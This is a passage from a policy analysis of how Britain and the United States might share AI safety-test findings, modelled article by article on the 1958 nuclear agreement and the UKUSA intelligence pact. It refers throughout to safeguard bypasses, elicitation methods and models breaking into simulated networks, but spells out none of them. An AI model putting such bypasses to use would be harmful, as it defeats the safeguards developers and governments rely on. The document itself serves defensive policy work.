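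The United States also stood to learn from Britain. Before one series of British tests, the American unit that monitored foreign explosions wanted British data on the radioactive debris, from which it would learn a good deal about how British weapons worked. It argued that the 1954 Act already allowed the exchange, since the American side would disclose nothing about its own designs. The strongest American praise came after the agreement took effect, when weapon designers from the two countries met in August and September 1958 and the AEC then told the Joint Committee that some British advances would benefit the United States. Macmillan noted in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving. Their surprise may help explain why the exchange lasted, though Congress had already allowed it by then.

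Sputnik explains the timing better. Eisenhower had disliked the McMahon Act for years, yet the Soviet test of 1953 had led only to the narrow law of 1954. After Sputnik, he could present sharing as a way to catch up. Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958) repeated an argument from earlier that year that it was "wasteful in the extreme" for allies to spend talent and money on problems their friends had already solved. But the Soviet threat does not explain why Britain got so much more than West Germany, which was far closer to the Soviet army.

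Personal diplomacy also helped. Strauss had long been hostile to sharing with Britain, but changed his mind while working with Edwin Plowden, who ran Britain's atomic energy authority. Eisenhower won over the new chairman of the Joint Committee, Carl Durham. Below them, scientists, defence officials and intelligence officers in both countries had wanted closer cooperation for years and helped decide what it should cover. Many of the Americans among them are hard to identify because open cooperation before 1958 could have been a crime. Goodwill was not always enough, since Eisenhower had wanted to share submarine technology in 1956 but backed down.

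The launch of Sputnik probably helped leaders who already wanted a deal win the votes for it, and Britain was the ally that could benefit because it had its own nuclear weapons. The British also knew which facts they wanted about American weapons, down to the weight, dimensions and firing sequence, before the Americans had agreed among themselves what to offer. A government that wants an AI exchange could prepare a similar list in advance, because the political opportunity may come suddenly.

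### Which laws apply to AI findings

No equivalent of the McMahon Act appears to cover AI findings. American law does not make these findings secret from the moment they exist or impose a blanket ban on sharing them with allies. Officials need only an ordinary release decision to share even a classified finding with Britain. The two governments could therefore start exchanging many findings without new legislation.

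Nuclear weapons are an important exception. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* still forbids the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations unless a specific section authorises it, and that section, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, keeps the 1958 legal tests almost word for word. If American testers checked whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, their answer key would probably be Restricted Data, and so might the model's best attempts. The American institute would have to send such material to London under the 1958 agreement, to people with the right clearances, rather than as ordinary test results.

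Company secrets are a more common obstacle. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. British testers owe developers duties of confidence, and the Official Secrets Act restricts what they can disclose. Export controls may also apply, particularly if a finding comes with part of the model. The quickest solution would be a clause in each testing agreement that lets the institute share hazardous findings with a named foreign partner. A statute would not depend on each company's consent, but it would take longer, and Congress might add conditions as it did in 1958.

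A greater danger is that Congress might pass an AI secrecy law in a hurry, perhaps after a serious attack, without considering allies. The 2024 memorandum would not protect Britain from such a law, just as the Quebec Agreement did not protect it in 1946. Britain would do well to ask for an exchange clause while any such bill is still in draft. Even a good clause might only permit sharing. Under the 1958 amendment, the president "may" authorise it, and a similar AI law would allow the United States to warn Britain but would not require it to.

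### Whether testing skill is enough

The "substantial progress" test made sense because another country's designs add less to the destructive power of a country that already has bombs. The same reasoning applies to some AI findings. A team that regularly finds ways past safeguards gains little ability to do harm from learning one more. It can also check the report and test whether the developer's repair works. A government without such a team could do little with a bypass except store it, and might fail to keep it secret.

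A partner for exchanging AI test results should be judged on how well it can reproduce, improve and protect a finding, not on whether it builds leading models, which is the closest AI equivalent of building weapons. Britain would do badly on building models, but the British institute has a strong case on the first measure. It is much better funded than its American counterpart, and it helped build the Zero Energy network. Like the British weapons programme in 1958, it has its own facilities and trained staff, not just one or two good results.

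Britain's skill at testing AI models gives it less independence than its nuclear weapons did. Washington could not have stopped Britain from building bombs, but in the autumn of 2026 it delayed British tests of American models. An institute that loses early access keeps its staff and methods, but its results arrive later and are less valuable to exchange. It can reduce this risk by working on models that anyone can download. These trail the leading closed models by only months, so the institute could still test fairly recent models if it lost access.

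Skill at testing AI is also harder to prove than a nuclear explosion, which other countries' instruments can detect. An institute eager to impress an ally may be tempted to play down its failures, as Macmillan was after the Windscale fire. As a fair check, both institutes could test the same downloadable model separately, then compare their scores and methods. Britain also has a reason not to wait, because its testers may lose any lead they have now. It let Roosevelt's offer pass when it thought it was ahead, and was in a weaker position by the time it wanted a deal.

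But a capability test would do harm if it applied to every finding, because a country with no AI testers still needs to know if its hospitals run vulnerable software. American nuclear law already sets different requirements for different kinds of data. Since 1954, allies without nuclear weapons have been eligible for data that helps them plan their defence. In 1994, Congress added a category of data for controlling nuclear materials and verifying treaties. Under the U.S. Code, a country can receive this data without having nuclear weapons or a role in America's defence. An AI law could likewise reserve bypasses and elicitation methods for partners with strong testing teams, while letting officials warn any government whose systems were at risk.

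## Writing the terms on the pattern of the 1958 agreement

Where the law allows an exchange, officials still have to write down what each side will send and what the other may do with it. The 1958 agreement is a natural pattern because the United States and the United Kingdom have used it for 68 years and revised it as their work changed. According to the US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), it is the most comprehensive agreement of its kind the United States has with any country, and the two sides have amended it ten times.

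The original agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), has twelve articles. The 1959 amendment added Article III bis.

| Article | What it does | In an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Commits each side to share unless it judges the risk unreasonable | Almost unchanged, but naming who makes the judgement |
| II | Lists the purposes of sharing and who decides what is necessary | Same structure, new purposes |
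| III | Has the US government authorise a company to sell Britain a submarine reactor | A possible model for access to unreleased AI models |
| III bis | Covers weapon parts and nuclear materials | Almost no counterpart |
| IV | Makes the recipient responsible for how it uses information, with no promise of accuracy | Almost unchanged |
| V | Limits use to defence plans and bars the transfer of weapons | New list of uses; the bar on weapons does not translate |
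| VI | Sets minimum security and lets the supplier limit who sees an item | Supplier's power unchanged; the minimum must rise over time |
| VII | Restricts passing items to other countries | Almost unchanged |
| VIII | Requires agreed classification policies | Unchanged, with dates for lifting secrecy |
| IX | Divides rights in inventions that use shared information | Needs to cover methods and software |
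| X | Brings work under the 1955 agreements into the new one | Could do the same for the 2024 memorandum |
| XI | Defines the terms | Needs a new definition of covered information |
| XII | Sets the rules for ending the agreement | Almost unchanged |

### The supplier's own judgement of risk

Article I contains the main promise and the main exception to it. Each government "will communicate to and exchange with" the other the information that later articles describe, if it determines that this will promote its own defence and security without unreasonable risk. The promise holds only while both countries belong to a mutual defence arrangement, in practice NATO, and contribute substantially to it.

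The exception matches the American law of 1958, which requires the president to make the same determination. Presidents still make it in writing. George W. Bush, in a memorandum reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004), approved an amendment and found that carrying it out would not create an unreasonable risk. *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement* (Biden, 2024) covers the latest amendment. Each determination applies to a whole programme of cooperation, while officials decide on individual items. Since 2024 the agreement has expressly required the supplier to apply its own internal processes when it shares information.

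A government can therefore withhold any item it considers too risky without breaking the agreement. Its partner can complain but has nowhere to appeal, because under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) the two sides settle disagreements only by consulting each other. The agreement enables exchange more than it compels it, but it is still valuable to both sides because officials who want to share have the legal authority and know the conditions in advance, while those who don't are supposed to have a security reason.

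An AI agreement could copy Article I almost word for word. Britain would then send the note on the safeguard bypass unless a British official judged the risk unreasonable. But the agreement would need to name the official who makes that judgement, because in the United States it could be one of several. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, links the directive to a disagreement over a way to bypass the safeguards. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked for the hold on British testing. The NSA director decides which models count as covered. If the agreement named nobody, any of these officials could block an exchange and none would be responsible for making one happen.

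The supplier should also have to record its reason for each refusal, because otherwise Britain could not tell a security refusal from a commercial one. Article I allows only reasons of defence and security, so the claim that the US government was entitled to test models first "because they're American companies" would not be a valid reason. The supplier could write "We have not yet protected our own networks" without revealing the finding, and Britain would then know roughly when to ask again.

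### Who decides what is necessary

Article II divides information into two groups and gives the supplier more control over the second.

Paragraph A covers the information that the two governments have "jointly determined to be necessary" for five purposes: making defence plans, training people, judging what enemies could do with atomic weapons, developing aircraft and missiles that can carry the weapons, and developing military reactors. Under the 1955 agreement (UK Foreign Office, 1955), each supplier alone decided what was necessary to send. The 1958 wording gave the recipient a say in the decision, but both sides had to agree.

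Paragraph B covers other secret information about atomic weapons, including how to design and make them. The supplier decides, after consulting the recipient, whether the information is necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop and manufacture weapons. It makes sense for the supplier to decide, since these are its most dangerous secrets. The consultation is useful because a supplier often can't tell what its partner lacks. Without it, American designers might have spent months preparing to explain something their British colleagues had already worked out.

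AI findings divide in a similar way. The two institutes could jointly decide to exchange the less dangerous material, such as headline scores, descriptions of how they ran each test, and warnings that help protect government systems. Elicitation methods, safeguard bypasses and dangerous test items belong under the second rule, where the supplier decides after consultation whether to share them.

Neither rule works well for an unexpected finding. If American testers find the flaw in the server software, British officials cannot help decide whether they need to know about it without learning that it exists. The two governments would have to make the joint decision in advance for a whole category, such as flaws in software that the other country's hospitals, banks or power stations use. Consultation over a bypass raises a milder form of the same problem, since asking whether Britain wants it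 reveals that there is one. The American side could describe the bypass in general terms, giving the company, the kind of harm and how often it works, and withhold the wording until both sides agreed that it was worth sending.

The standard of necessity is also too strict for AI. British testers could often find a similar bypass themselves, given time, so an American official could truthfully say that no particular bypass was necessary. A better standard would be whether the information would materially improve the recipient's ability to test models or prevent their misuse.

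### What counts as covered AI information

Definitions are the hardest part to adapt for an AI agreement. The drafters of the 1958 agreement could define most of what they were sharing by its classification. Article XI covered anything that either government had classified as Confidential or higher, including Restricted Data. American nuclear secrets are classified automatically, so few important ones could fall outside the agreement by accident. AI findings are not, so an AI agreement that copied this definition would miss every dangerous finding that nobody had classified.

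The 2024 amendment solves much of this problem. It extended Article II to technical data subject to export controls and to "Controlled Unclassified Information", which is not classified but which officials must protect by law or policy. The recipient must protect this unclassified material at least as well as the supplier does. The amendment also treats anything Britain marks Official-Sensitive, a marking below Secret, as classified information, and the United States protects it under separate written procedures. A British tester could use that marking for the bypass note, so an AI agreement would benefit from borrowing all of these provisions.

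An agreement that covers export-controlled data does not by itself license anyone to export it. Article V requires each government to follow its own laws and regulations, so a directive like the one Anthropic received in June would still have blocked a transfer. To allow such transfers, the US government would have to issue a standing licence or exemption alongside an AI agreement.

An AI agreement also has to define what information it covers. Article XI of the 1958 agreement defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or help develop one. A test based on principal purpose doesn't work for AI, because the same model that can break into a simulated network is used mostly to write emails and computer code. The definition has to depend on what the information could be used to do.

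*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a starting point for deciding what the two institutes should share with a wider network of national institutes. It assesses each kind of information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The paper concludes that test standards and testing software are safe to share, while results shared after a model's release and detailed test methods need case-by-case decisions. It would limit results shared before release, access to unreleased models, and company secrets such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to trusted allies, if anyone.

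These are good questions for a drafter, but the categories are too broad to serve as treaty definitions, and Thurnherr recommends dividing them further. "Evaluation results", for instance, could mean the score of seven out of ten or a transcript of how the model got that score. Timing also matters more in this scheme than it would between two governments that both test before release.

Negotiators could instead borrow the term "covered frontier model" from Executive Order 14409. That would be precise, but RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria. If a treaty used the term, the NSA director could change what Britain was entitled to receive by moving the threshold, perhaps without Britain knowing. The term would also exclude findings about biological weapons.

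A workable definition might cover any non-public result, test item or method that either government obtains by testing an AI model, if it could help someone cause serious harm or help the other government prevent it. The definition should refer to governments rather than institutes, because NIST says that staff from across the American government may take part in the American institute's tests, and that developers have agreed that some of these tests can take place in classified settings. The reference to preventing harm would cover headline scores and warnings. The definition should exclude model weights, which belong to the companies, and leave Restricted Data to the 1958 agreement.

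An annex could list examples of each kind of finding, and officials should be able to update it without renegotiating the treaty, because AI terms go out of date even faster than the security terms in the nuclear agreement. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2014) includes an article that only added "or equivalent" after the name of a British security marking. The governments adopted a simpler procedure only in 2024. Either can now notify the other of a change in its security terminology, and the new term applies once both have confirmed it in writing.

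### Accuracy and permitted use

Under Article IV, the supplier does not promise that its information is accurate, complete or suitable for any particular purpose, and the recipient is responsible for how it uses the information. Without this rule, a cautious government might send only finished, thoroughly checked work, for fear that its partner would blame it for an accident. Britain originally also had to cover any American liability for damage from the submarine reactor once the reactor had left the United States. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the 2024 amendment replaced that duty with a waiver of claims. The recipient now gives up all claims against the supplier and its employees over the use of what they sent, except those under a contract.

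AI testers need this protection from liability at least as much as weapon designers do. A test that lasts a few days produces provisional results, and better tools can raise a score from two to seven. If British testers send the first score and the Americans rely on it, Britain should not be liable for the consequences. Otherwise, Britain will wait until it has the second score before sharing its results.

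However, the clause should not excuse careless reporting. An AI clause could require the supplier to state which version of the model it tested, with what tools, over how many attempts, and whether the safeguards were on. It could also require the supplier to promptly correct any mistakes it finds. The waiver would bind only the two governments, so a developer that lost customers over a wrong result could still sue if national law allowed it.

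In 1958, Article V let the recipient use the information only to prepare or carry out defence plans in the mutual interests of the two countries, unless they agreed on a civil use. Article II already listed evaluating potential enemies' capabilities as a reason for sharing, but Article V did not expressly allow that use until the 2014 amendment.

"Defence plans" would be a poor limit for AI findings. It could stop a health ministry from using a warning it needs, and it could let an intelligence agency exploit the server flaw by arguing that breaking into an adversary's network serves the mutual defence. An AI agreement should instead list the permitted uses: testing models, protecting systems and getting weaknesses repaired. Any other use, including offensive use, would need the supplier's consent. The agencies that collect such flaws may resist a general rule, but the supplier could still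 use its power to attach conditions to set the limit for each item.

The agreement should also forbid governments from using findings to help their own companies. RUSI reports that a group of firms including BAE Systems plans to build a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. An American developer would not want information about its unreleased model's weaknesses and abilities to reach that project through the British government, and American officials could cite that risk as a reason to share less.

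Article V also bans the transfer of atomic weapons. The ban allowed the two governments to share a great deal about weapons while stating truthfully that neither was giving the other a bomb. Defence officials still rely on it when critics argue that the arrangement breaks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The distinction between a weapon and information about it is clear for bombs, because turning a design into a weapon takes factories and plutonium. It largely disappears for a safeguard bypass, because the two-page note describing the prompt also contains it, and anyone with access to the model can copy and use it. An AI agreement could still ban the transfer of model weights or finished attack software, but its negotiators could not honestly claim that everything else was harmless.

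### Security and onward sharing

Article VI requires each government to give the other's secrets full protection under their security arrangements. Neither may apply standards less strict than those in force when the agreement began. The detailed rules are in a security annex, which the two governments revised in 2004 to match their current practice on vetting people and guarding buildings.

For AI findings, a minimum that only stops security standards from falling would soon be inadequate. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy suggests that a computer system secure enough for hazardous findings when the two sides sign might be vulnerable to criminals a year later. The agreement could require both institutes to test the systems that hold shared findings against each new leading model, and to move the findings somewhere safer if a model breaks in. Both institutes already have the people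 and tools to do this.

The same article lets the supplier decide how widely the recipient may distribute an item, name the categories of people who may see it and add any other restriction it thinks necessary. An AI agreement can copy this unchanged. Britain might allow three named testers at the American institute to read the note on a bypass but forbid them to keep it on a shared drive. It might also name the engineers at the AI company who could repair the weakness, if the note's marking and national rules allowed them to see it. Governments mostly use this power in nuclear work to limit who sees an item, but for AI it is just as useful for giving access to someone outside government.

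Article VII, the third-party rule, in 1958 let the recipient pass an item to another country if the supplier authorised it, or had told the recipient that the same country already had the information. The UK Foreign Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1959) tightened the first route. The supplier must now also confirm that it has met every requirement of its own law for giving the item to that country directly. This prevents the supplier's law from being bypassed through an ally, so an American official could not let Britain give France a design if Congress had not allowed the United States to do so.

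An AI agreement can keep the tightened rule. If American law or a company's contract prevented the United States from sending a finding to Canada, the United States could not authorise Britain to send it either. The rule would still allow the two governments to make separate agreements with other countries, as Article VII does. They might give permission in advance for urgent warnings, so that Britain could tell Canada about a flaw in hospital software without first having to reach an American official.

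Article V preserves any other lawful channel between the two governments, and an AI agreement should do the same. Otherwise a lawyer might argue that a finding had to go through the new agreement even though GCHQ and the NSA could already exchange it under UKUSA.

### Classification, publication and inventions

Two governments can protect secrets equally well and still disagree about what should be secret. If Britain published something that the United States classified, the American effort to protect it would be wasted. Article VIII therefore commits both governments to agreed classification policies and continued consultation.

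AI test results carry this risk because the British institute publishes much of its work, while the main American tests of hacking ability are classified. British testers might publish a success rate without knowing that an American official had classified a similar number for the same model. A joint guide could settle such cases in advance, for instance by treating headline scores as publishable and bypasses as secret until the developer has fixed them. It should also specify when secrecy ends. Facts about weapon design can remain dangerous for decades, whereas most bypasses lose their value once the developer has fixed them. The guide could give each finding a review date or link its release to the fix.

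Since 2024 the nuclear agreement has also required both governments to review any publication that uses or derives from shared information. A university laboratory can tolerate a slow review of a physics paper, but a testing institute cannot wait that long to warn the public about a model already on sale. An AI version needs a review deadline of perhaps ten working days. If the partner has not replied by then, the institute could publish scores and general conclusions but would still have to withhold methods.

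Article IX covers inventions that the recipient makes using the supplier's secrets. If American designers share a technique and a British government laboratory turns it into a patentable invention, Britain must transfer its rights within the United States to the American government, but keeps a free licence there for government and mutual defence purposes. It must also give the American government a free licence for the same purposes elsewhere. Neither side then has to pay to use an invention based on its own secrets. The agreement also restricts patent applications, because a published patent would reveal the secret.

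Patents matter less for AI testing, where the most valuable product is usually a method or software that its maker never patents. The principle still applies, so if American testers improve a British elicitation method, Britain should be able to use the improved version free of charge. An AI clause would have to grant this right explicitly, because the nuclear text defines only rights in inventions and discoveries.

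It is also hard to decide when one method derives from another. An American tester who has read about one bypass may find a second a month later and not know whether the first suggested it. The two institutes could keep dated records of their own work, as inventors do, and treat a finding as derived only if it reproduces a specific part of what the partner sent. A broader rule would make testers reluctant to read each other's notes, because their own later discoveries might come under the partner's control.

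### The submarine reactor and the weapon parts

Article III seems to have the least to do with AI. It committed the American government to authorising "a person", in practice a company, to sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, along with the secret information Britain needed to build and run such plants. The government would also authorise sales of replacement fuel for ten years.

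Yet the reactor provision is the part of the agreement closest to the problem of unreleased AI models. The American government promised only to let a private company supply the reactor, on terms the government found acceptable. A similar clause could commit it to letting American developers give the British institute early access to their models. Had such a clause existed in September 2026, Britain could have cited it when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back. Britain would still need each developer's consent.

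The choice between "will" and "may" would matter. Under the 1958 agreement, the US government "will authorize" the sale of one submarine plant. The 2014 amendment extended the article to later submarine plants but changed the wording to "may authorize", and the 2024 version, which lets each country supply the other, also uses "may". Negotiators seem to have found it easier to promise one known item than an open-ended series. Britain might have more success asking for a firm promise about each developer's next major model than about all future ones.

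In May 1959 the two governments added Article III bis to the agreement, and it took effect that July. Macmillan told Parliament that the article would let Britain buy components of atomic weapons other than the warheads, and let nuclear materials move in both directions (Hansard, 1959).

An exchange of test results would include no close equivalent of plutonium. Both sides could exchange simulated networks such as Zero Energy, which are more like equipment, but the sender of a digital copy keeps the original. Under the nuclear agreement, if a recipient mixes transferred material with its own stock, it may use the mixture for other purposes as long as it sets aside an equal amount for the agreed one. This rule could not apply to a test method, because a government that has learned one cannot set aside an equal amount of it.

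### The ten-year renewals and their end in 2024

Only Article III bis of the 1958 agreement had an expiry date, at first 31 December 1969, although people sometimes describe the whole agreement as having expired and been renewed every ten years. The information article had no expiry date. A minister's answer in Hansard (1995) lists six amendments between 1969 and 1994 and gives their main purpose as extending Article III bis. The extension agreed in 1984 was for ten years, from 1985 to 1994, and further ten-year extensions followed in 1994, 2004 and 2014.

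The 2024 amendment deleted the date, making the entire agreement permanent unless the governments end it. It took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior defence official, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that there was no practical reason to revisit the article at a fixed date and that either government could still ask for a review. The committee's transcript, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), shows that the peers were unimpressed. Pitt-Rashid had called many of the changes housekeeping, but withdrew the word after Lord Boateng pointed out that Parliament was losing a regular chance to examine the agreement. Pitt-Rashid also conceded that keeping the date would have been no great disadvantage.

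The UK Parliament's *UK's nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee* (2024) records that the committee asked the government to report to Parliament on the agreement every ten years. The committee noted that the renewals had also been useful opportunities to change other parts of the text.

The peers' argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme lasts for decades and both governments need to know that parts and fuel will keep arriving, whereas AI testing changes so quickly that any agreement will need frequent correction. But an expiry date is a risky way to force a review, because a dispute or a crowded legislative timetable could end the exchange by accident. Drafters could make the agreement permanent and require a joint review every two years, with a public report to Parliament and Congress. The British government could promise Parliament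 a report without American consent. When Lord Hannay asked whether such a promise would conflict with the nuclear agreement, Pitt-Rashid did not believe it would.

### Ending the exchange

Article II, which covers the exchange of information, is the only part of the 1958 agreement that either government can end on its own. Originally, a government could do so with a year's notice, but only at the end of the first ten years or of any five-year term after that. The 1959 amendment moved the first exit date to 31 December 1969. The current text, compiled in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, no longer has the five-year terms and lets either government give a year's notice at any time.

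This lets a government that no longer trusts its partner stop the exchange, while both sides remain bound by their promises about what they have already shared. The security rules, the limits on use and the ban on onward sharing are in other articles, which remain in force. Since 2024 the text has also stated that these protections continue even if both governments choose to end the whole agreement.

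The notice period does not guarantee that sharing will continue until the agreement ends. Under Article I, a government that has given notice, or is displeased with its partner, can judge each new item too risky and send nothing for the entire year. Notice mainly gives officials time to finish joint projects and replace what they used to receive.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could keep the separate exit and the surviving protections as they are. But a year's notice is long for AI, and six months would be enough to complete any joint tests. They should also put urgent warnings in a separate article, outside the part that one government can end by notice. A government that has stopped sharing its best elicitation methods may still be willing to tell its former partner that a flaw in hospital software is putting patients at risk, and this would be easier if an agreed channel were still open.

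## Choosing between default and case-by-case sharing

Under the 1958 agreement, the supplying government shares a nuclear secret only after it has judged the risk and an official has approved. The UKUSA agreement, which British and American codebreakers adopted in 1946, uses the opposite rule: each side sends the other nearly everything it produces unless an official decides to withhold something. An AI exchange could share some findings by default and require case-by-case approval for the rest.

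### What the UKUSA agreement covers

The two countries signed the agreement, at first called BRUSA, on 5 March 1946. The National Archives' *Highlights Guide* describes a ten-page Top Secret document that continued a wartime practice. GCHQ and the NSA released it in June 2010. Negotiators had settled most of the terms by the previous November, in a draft that survives as the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). (The board supervised American military codebreaking.) The draft lists six kinds of work on foreign communications:

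- collecting traffic, which means intercepting messages
- acquiring communications documents and equipment, such as codebooks and cipher machines
- traffic analysis, which means studying who sends messages to whom, and when, without reading them
- cryptanalysis, or codebreaking
- decryption and translation
- acquiring information about how foreign communications organisations work, including their procedures and equipment

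Each side promises to give the other the products of all six. "Foreign" excludes the communications of the United States, the British Commonwealth and the British Empire, so the promise does not cover anything either side might learn by intercepting the other.

The exchange was "unrestricted on all work undertaken" unless one side asked to exclude something and the other agreed. For example, London had to ask Washington before withholding its work on one country's diplomatic messages, and was supposed to keep sending the material if Washington refused.

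Methods and techniques, such as a new way to attack a cipher, come under a looser rule. Either side may withhold one without the other's consent when its "special interests" require. But it must notify the other side and describe the method well enough, in its own judgment, to convey the significance. The partner therefore learns that the method exists and roughly why it matters, and can ask for it later.

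### The argument over exceptions

Sir Edward Travis, who ran Britain's codebreaking agency, went to Washington in the autumn of 1945 to propose a full partnership. According to minutes kept by the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945), he argued at a meeting on 15 October that the branches of codebreaking are hard to separate, so a limit on one weakens the others. He would accept only "open reservations" that both sides knew about and had agreed to. General Clayton Bissell of US Army intelligence also wanted few reservations, because they might make the partners suspicious of each other.

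The US Navy was more cautious. According to the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's (1945) minutes for 1 November, Travis said he had authority to arrange 100% collaboration. Admiral Joseph Redman, the board's chair, replied that the British could not expect that much. Travis accepted an exception for methods but had to refer it to London.

At the same meeting, General Preston Corderman proposed a weaker rule for products, replacing "agreement" with "notification", since the two sides might not always agree on an exclusion. Colonel Thomas Ervin preferred "agreement" because it would push the two sides to settle their differences, and the others accepted this. This gave each country a veto over the other's exclusions. It was a large concession, but either country could end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice.

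Corderman did win a change to the clause on supporting material from other sources. The draft had promised whatever was "necessary" for technical purposes. He pointed out that technicians would struggle to agree on what was necessary, and the meeting changed the word to "applicable". Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty if they copied the 1958 agreement's necessity standard.

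### Outside countries, security and liaison staff

UKUSA's third-party rule is much stricter than the one in the 1958 nuclear agreement. Article VII of that agreement controls what a recipient does with the supplier's information. UKUSA restricts any dealings with outside countries on communications intelligence, even if a member would share only its own work. Each side must first get the other's agreement and then share the results with the other. In the 1945 draft, neither side could tell an outside country that the agreement existed. Britain could hardly accept such a rule for AI, because its partnership with Germany would then need American permission.

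The draft also provided for identical security regulations. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.–British Comint Agreement* sets out the detailed rules of 1946 and 1948 side by side. Only people who needed an item for their work could see it, usually after vetting and a special briefing. Each country kept a complete list of those who received the most sensitive intelligence, and told the other roughly how many there were and in which departments. The side that produced an item could ask the other to restrict it to the highest level. Under the 1948 rules, people were not to go on missions where an enemy might capture them until a year after they had stopped handling the most sensitive material.

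Under the UKUSA agreement, neither the United States nor Britain could give intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless the other consented. The agreement is therefore a precedent for barring governments from using AI test results to help their own companies.

Each country also posts a senior liaison officer to the other. Under a revised text that the two agencies agreed informally in October 1956, liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the partner's agency that produce intelligence, except any part that holds material outside the exchange. The text is filed with *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), from the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB), which oversaw the British side. Under the 1948 rules, an agency did not have to send summaries it had made for its own use, but liaison officers could ask for the messages on which they were based. Such postings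 still existed in 2006, when the deputy American liaison officer in London wrote NSA's *The UKUSA SIGINT Relationship* for the agreement's sixtieth anniversary.

### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not sign the 1946 agreement, which treated them as neither parties nor third parties. Britain would tell the United States about its arrangements with them. The United States would deal with Australia and New Zealand only through Britain or with British approval, but it only had to hear Britain's views before completing an arrangement with Canada.

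Corderman worried that Canada could play the two larger countries off against each other. Travis thought control of codebreaking in Ottawa was still too unclear for new arrangements, so the negotiators left the existing ones alone. Canada was keen to take part. Minutes of the American board, by then renamed USCIB, record that a Canadian representative, Crean, wanted Canada to feel free to ask for any special intelligence that American centres produced. He also said that Canada could supply all its own material without a formal agreement.

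According to the NSA, the agreement expanded to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. These three countries did not get equal access. Under an appendix filed with the mid-1950s text from LSIB, they generally received only technical material relevant to their own tasks, and the head of GCHQ or the NSA decided what was relevant. Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly ran the centre in Melbourne, with GCHQ controlling its technical work. The centre exchanged material directly with the NSA on agreed tasks, but either could withhold items at its discretion in special circumstances.

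### What made the default workable

Two agencies that send each other everything can easily overwhelm each other with material they cannot use. The 1946 appendices committed each side to supply its intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently and without request", and to use common technical terms and layouts. The 1948 version added a shared way of grading the evidence from traffic analysis, so that a British analyst could tell whether an American identification was firm or a guess. Translators also had to label their own comments.

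In 1946 the two sides hoped to divide the work as far as possible and integrate it gradually. By 1948 they had concluded that neither could accept fixed tasks, because each had to be free to move staff to its own government's priorities. They divided some tasks informally instead. The side that took on a task would send the other the results and say as soon as possible if it had to stop. It would then try to keep intercepting any messages that only it could receive.

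The agencies also limited how much they sent each other. For traffic analysis, they sent finished reports first, added worksheets and summaries where the reports were not enough, and supplied unprocessed logs only on request. Under the 1946 rules, they could change the exchange if it took up too many staff. Two testing institutes could do the same, sending scores and test conditions automatically and full transcripts only when the other team asked.

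Most of these details were worked out after the main text. F. H. Hinsley, who drafted much of that text for the British, warned that waiting for the appendices would delay signing by many months. Participants in the November meeting agreed to bring the general agreement into force first and start work on the security rules at once. Under the 1956 revision, the two boards kept control of policy and left technical arrangements to the directors of GCHQ and the NSA, who could settle them by letter. An AI agreement could likewise leave its technical annex to the heads of the two institutes.

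### How default exchange compares with the nuclear rule

Default exchange is faster because nobody has to approve each item, and that speed can matter a lot for intelligence. According to The National Archives, GCHQ's reports on the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1949 cover thousands of intercepted communications, from a secret decree appointing an aviation chief to the transfer of cattle after locusts destroyed their grassland. An official who had to decide whether to release each one would soon have fallen behind, and some of the news would have been out of date when it arrived. Weapon designs, however, stay useful for years, so the designers who met in August 1958 lost little by waiting for the president to approve their topics.

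The two rules also differ in who must justify a decision. A nuclear official who wants to share must show that the exchange would serve defence without unreasonable risk. That official may be blamed if the item later leaks, while an official who withholds something useful will rarely be criticised. Officials who are unsure, overworked or away therefore tend to share less. Under UKUSA the same conditions favour sharing, because the exchange continues when an official does nothing.

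A supplier of nuclear information can withhold an item without breaking the agreement or revealing to its partner that the item exists. A UKUSA member that did the same would usually be breaking the agreement, but its partner might still not notice. Default sharing works only if members report what they withhold, although liaison officers and overlapping work make it harder to hide an exclusion. The reporting requirement also has gaps. NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005), a draft directive leaked by Edward Snowden, describes policies that would let either country act alone against the other's citizens.

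Default sharing does worst when an enemy gets a spy into one of the agencies, because the spy may then be able to reach the work of both. UKUSA's security rules limited what any one person could see, but each agency still held a large share of the other's secrets. Case-by-case sharing leaves the partner holding less, but losing it can still do harm, since officials may have approved the most valuable items precisely because the partner needed them.

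### The case for sending AI results within days

AI test results, like intercepts, lose their value quickly. The British institute published its GPT-6.2 Astra results 18 days after testing ended. A rule requiring both institutes to send each other results within three days of the end of testing would have guaranteed that American officials had the success rates by 16 November 2026, the day before the date on OpenAI's safety report.

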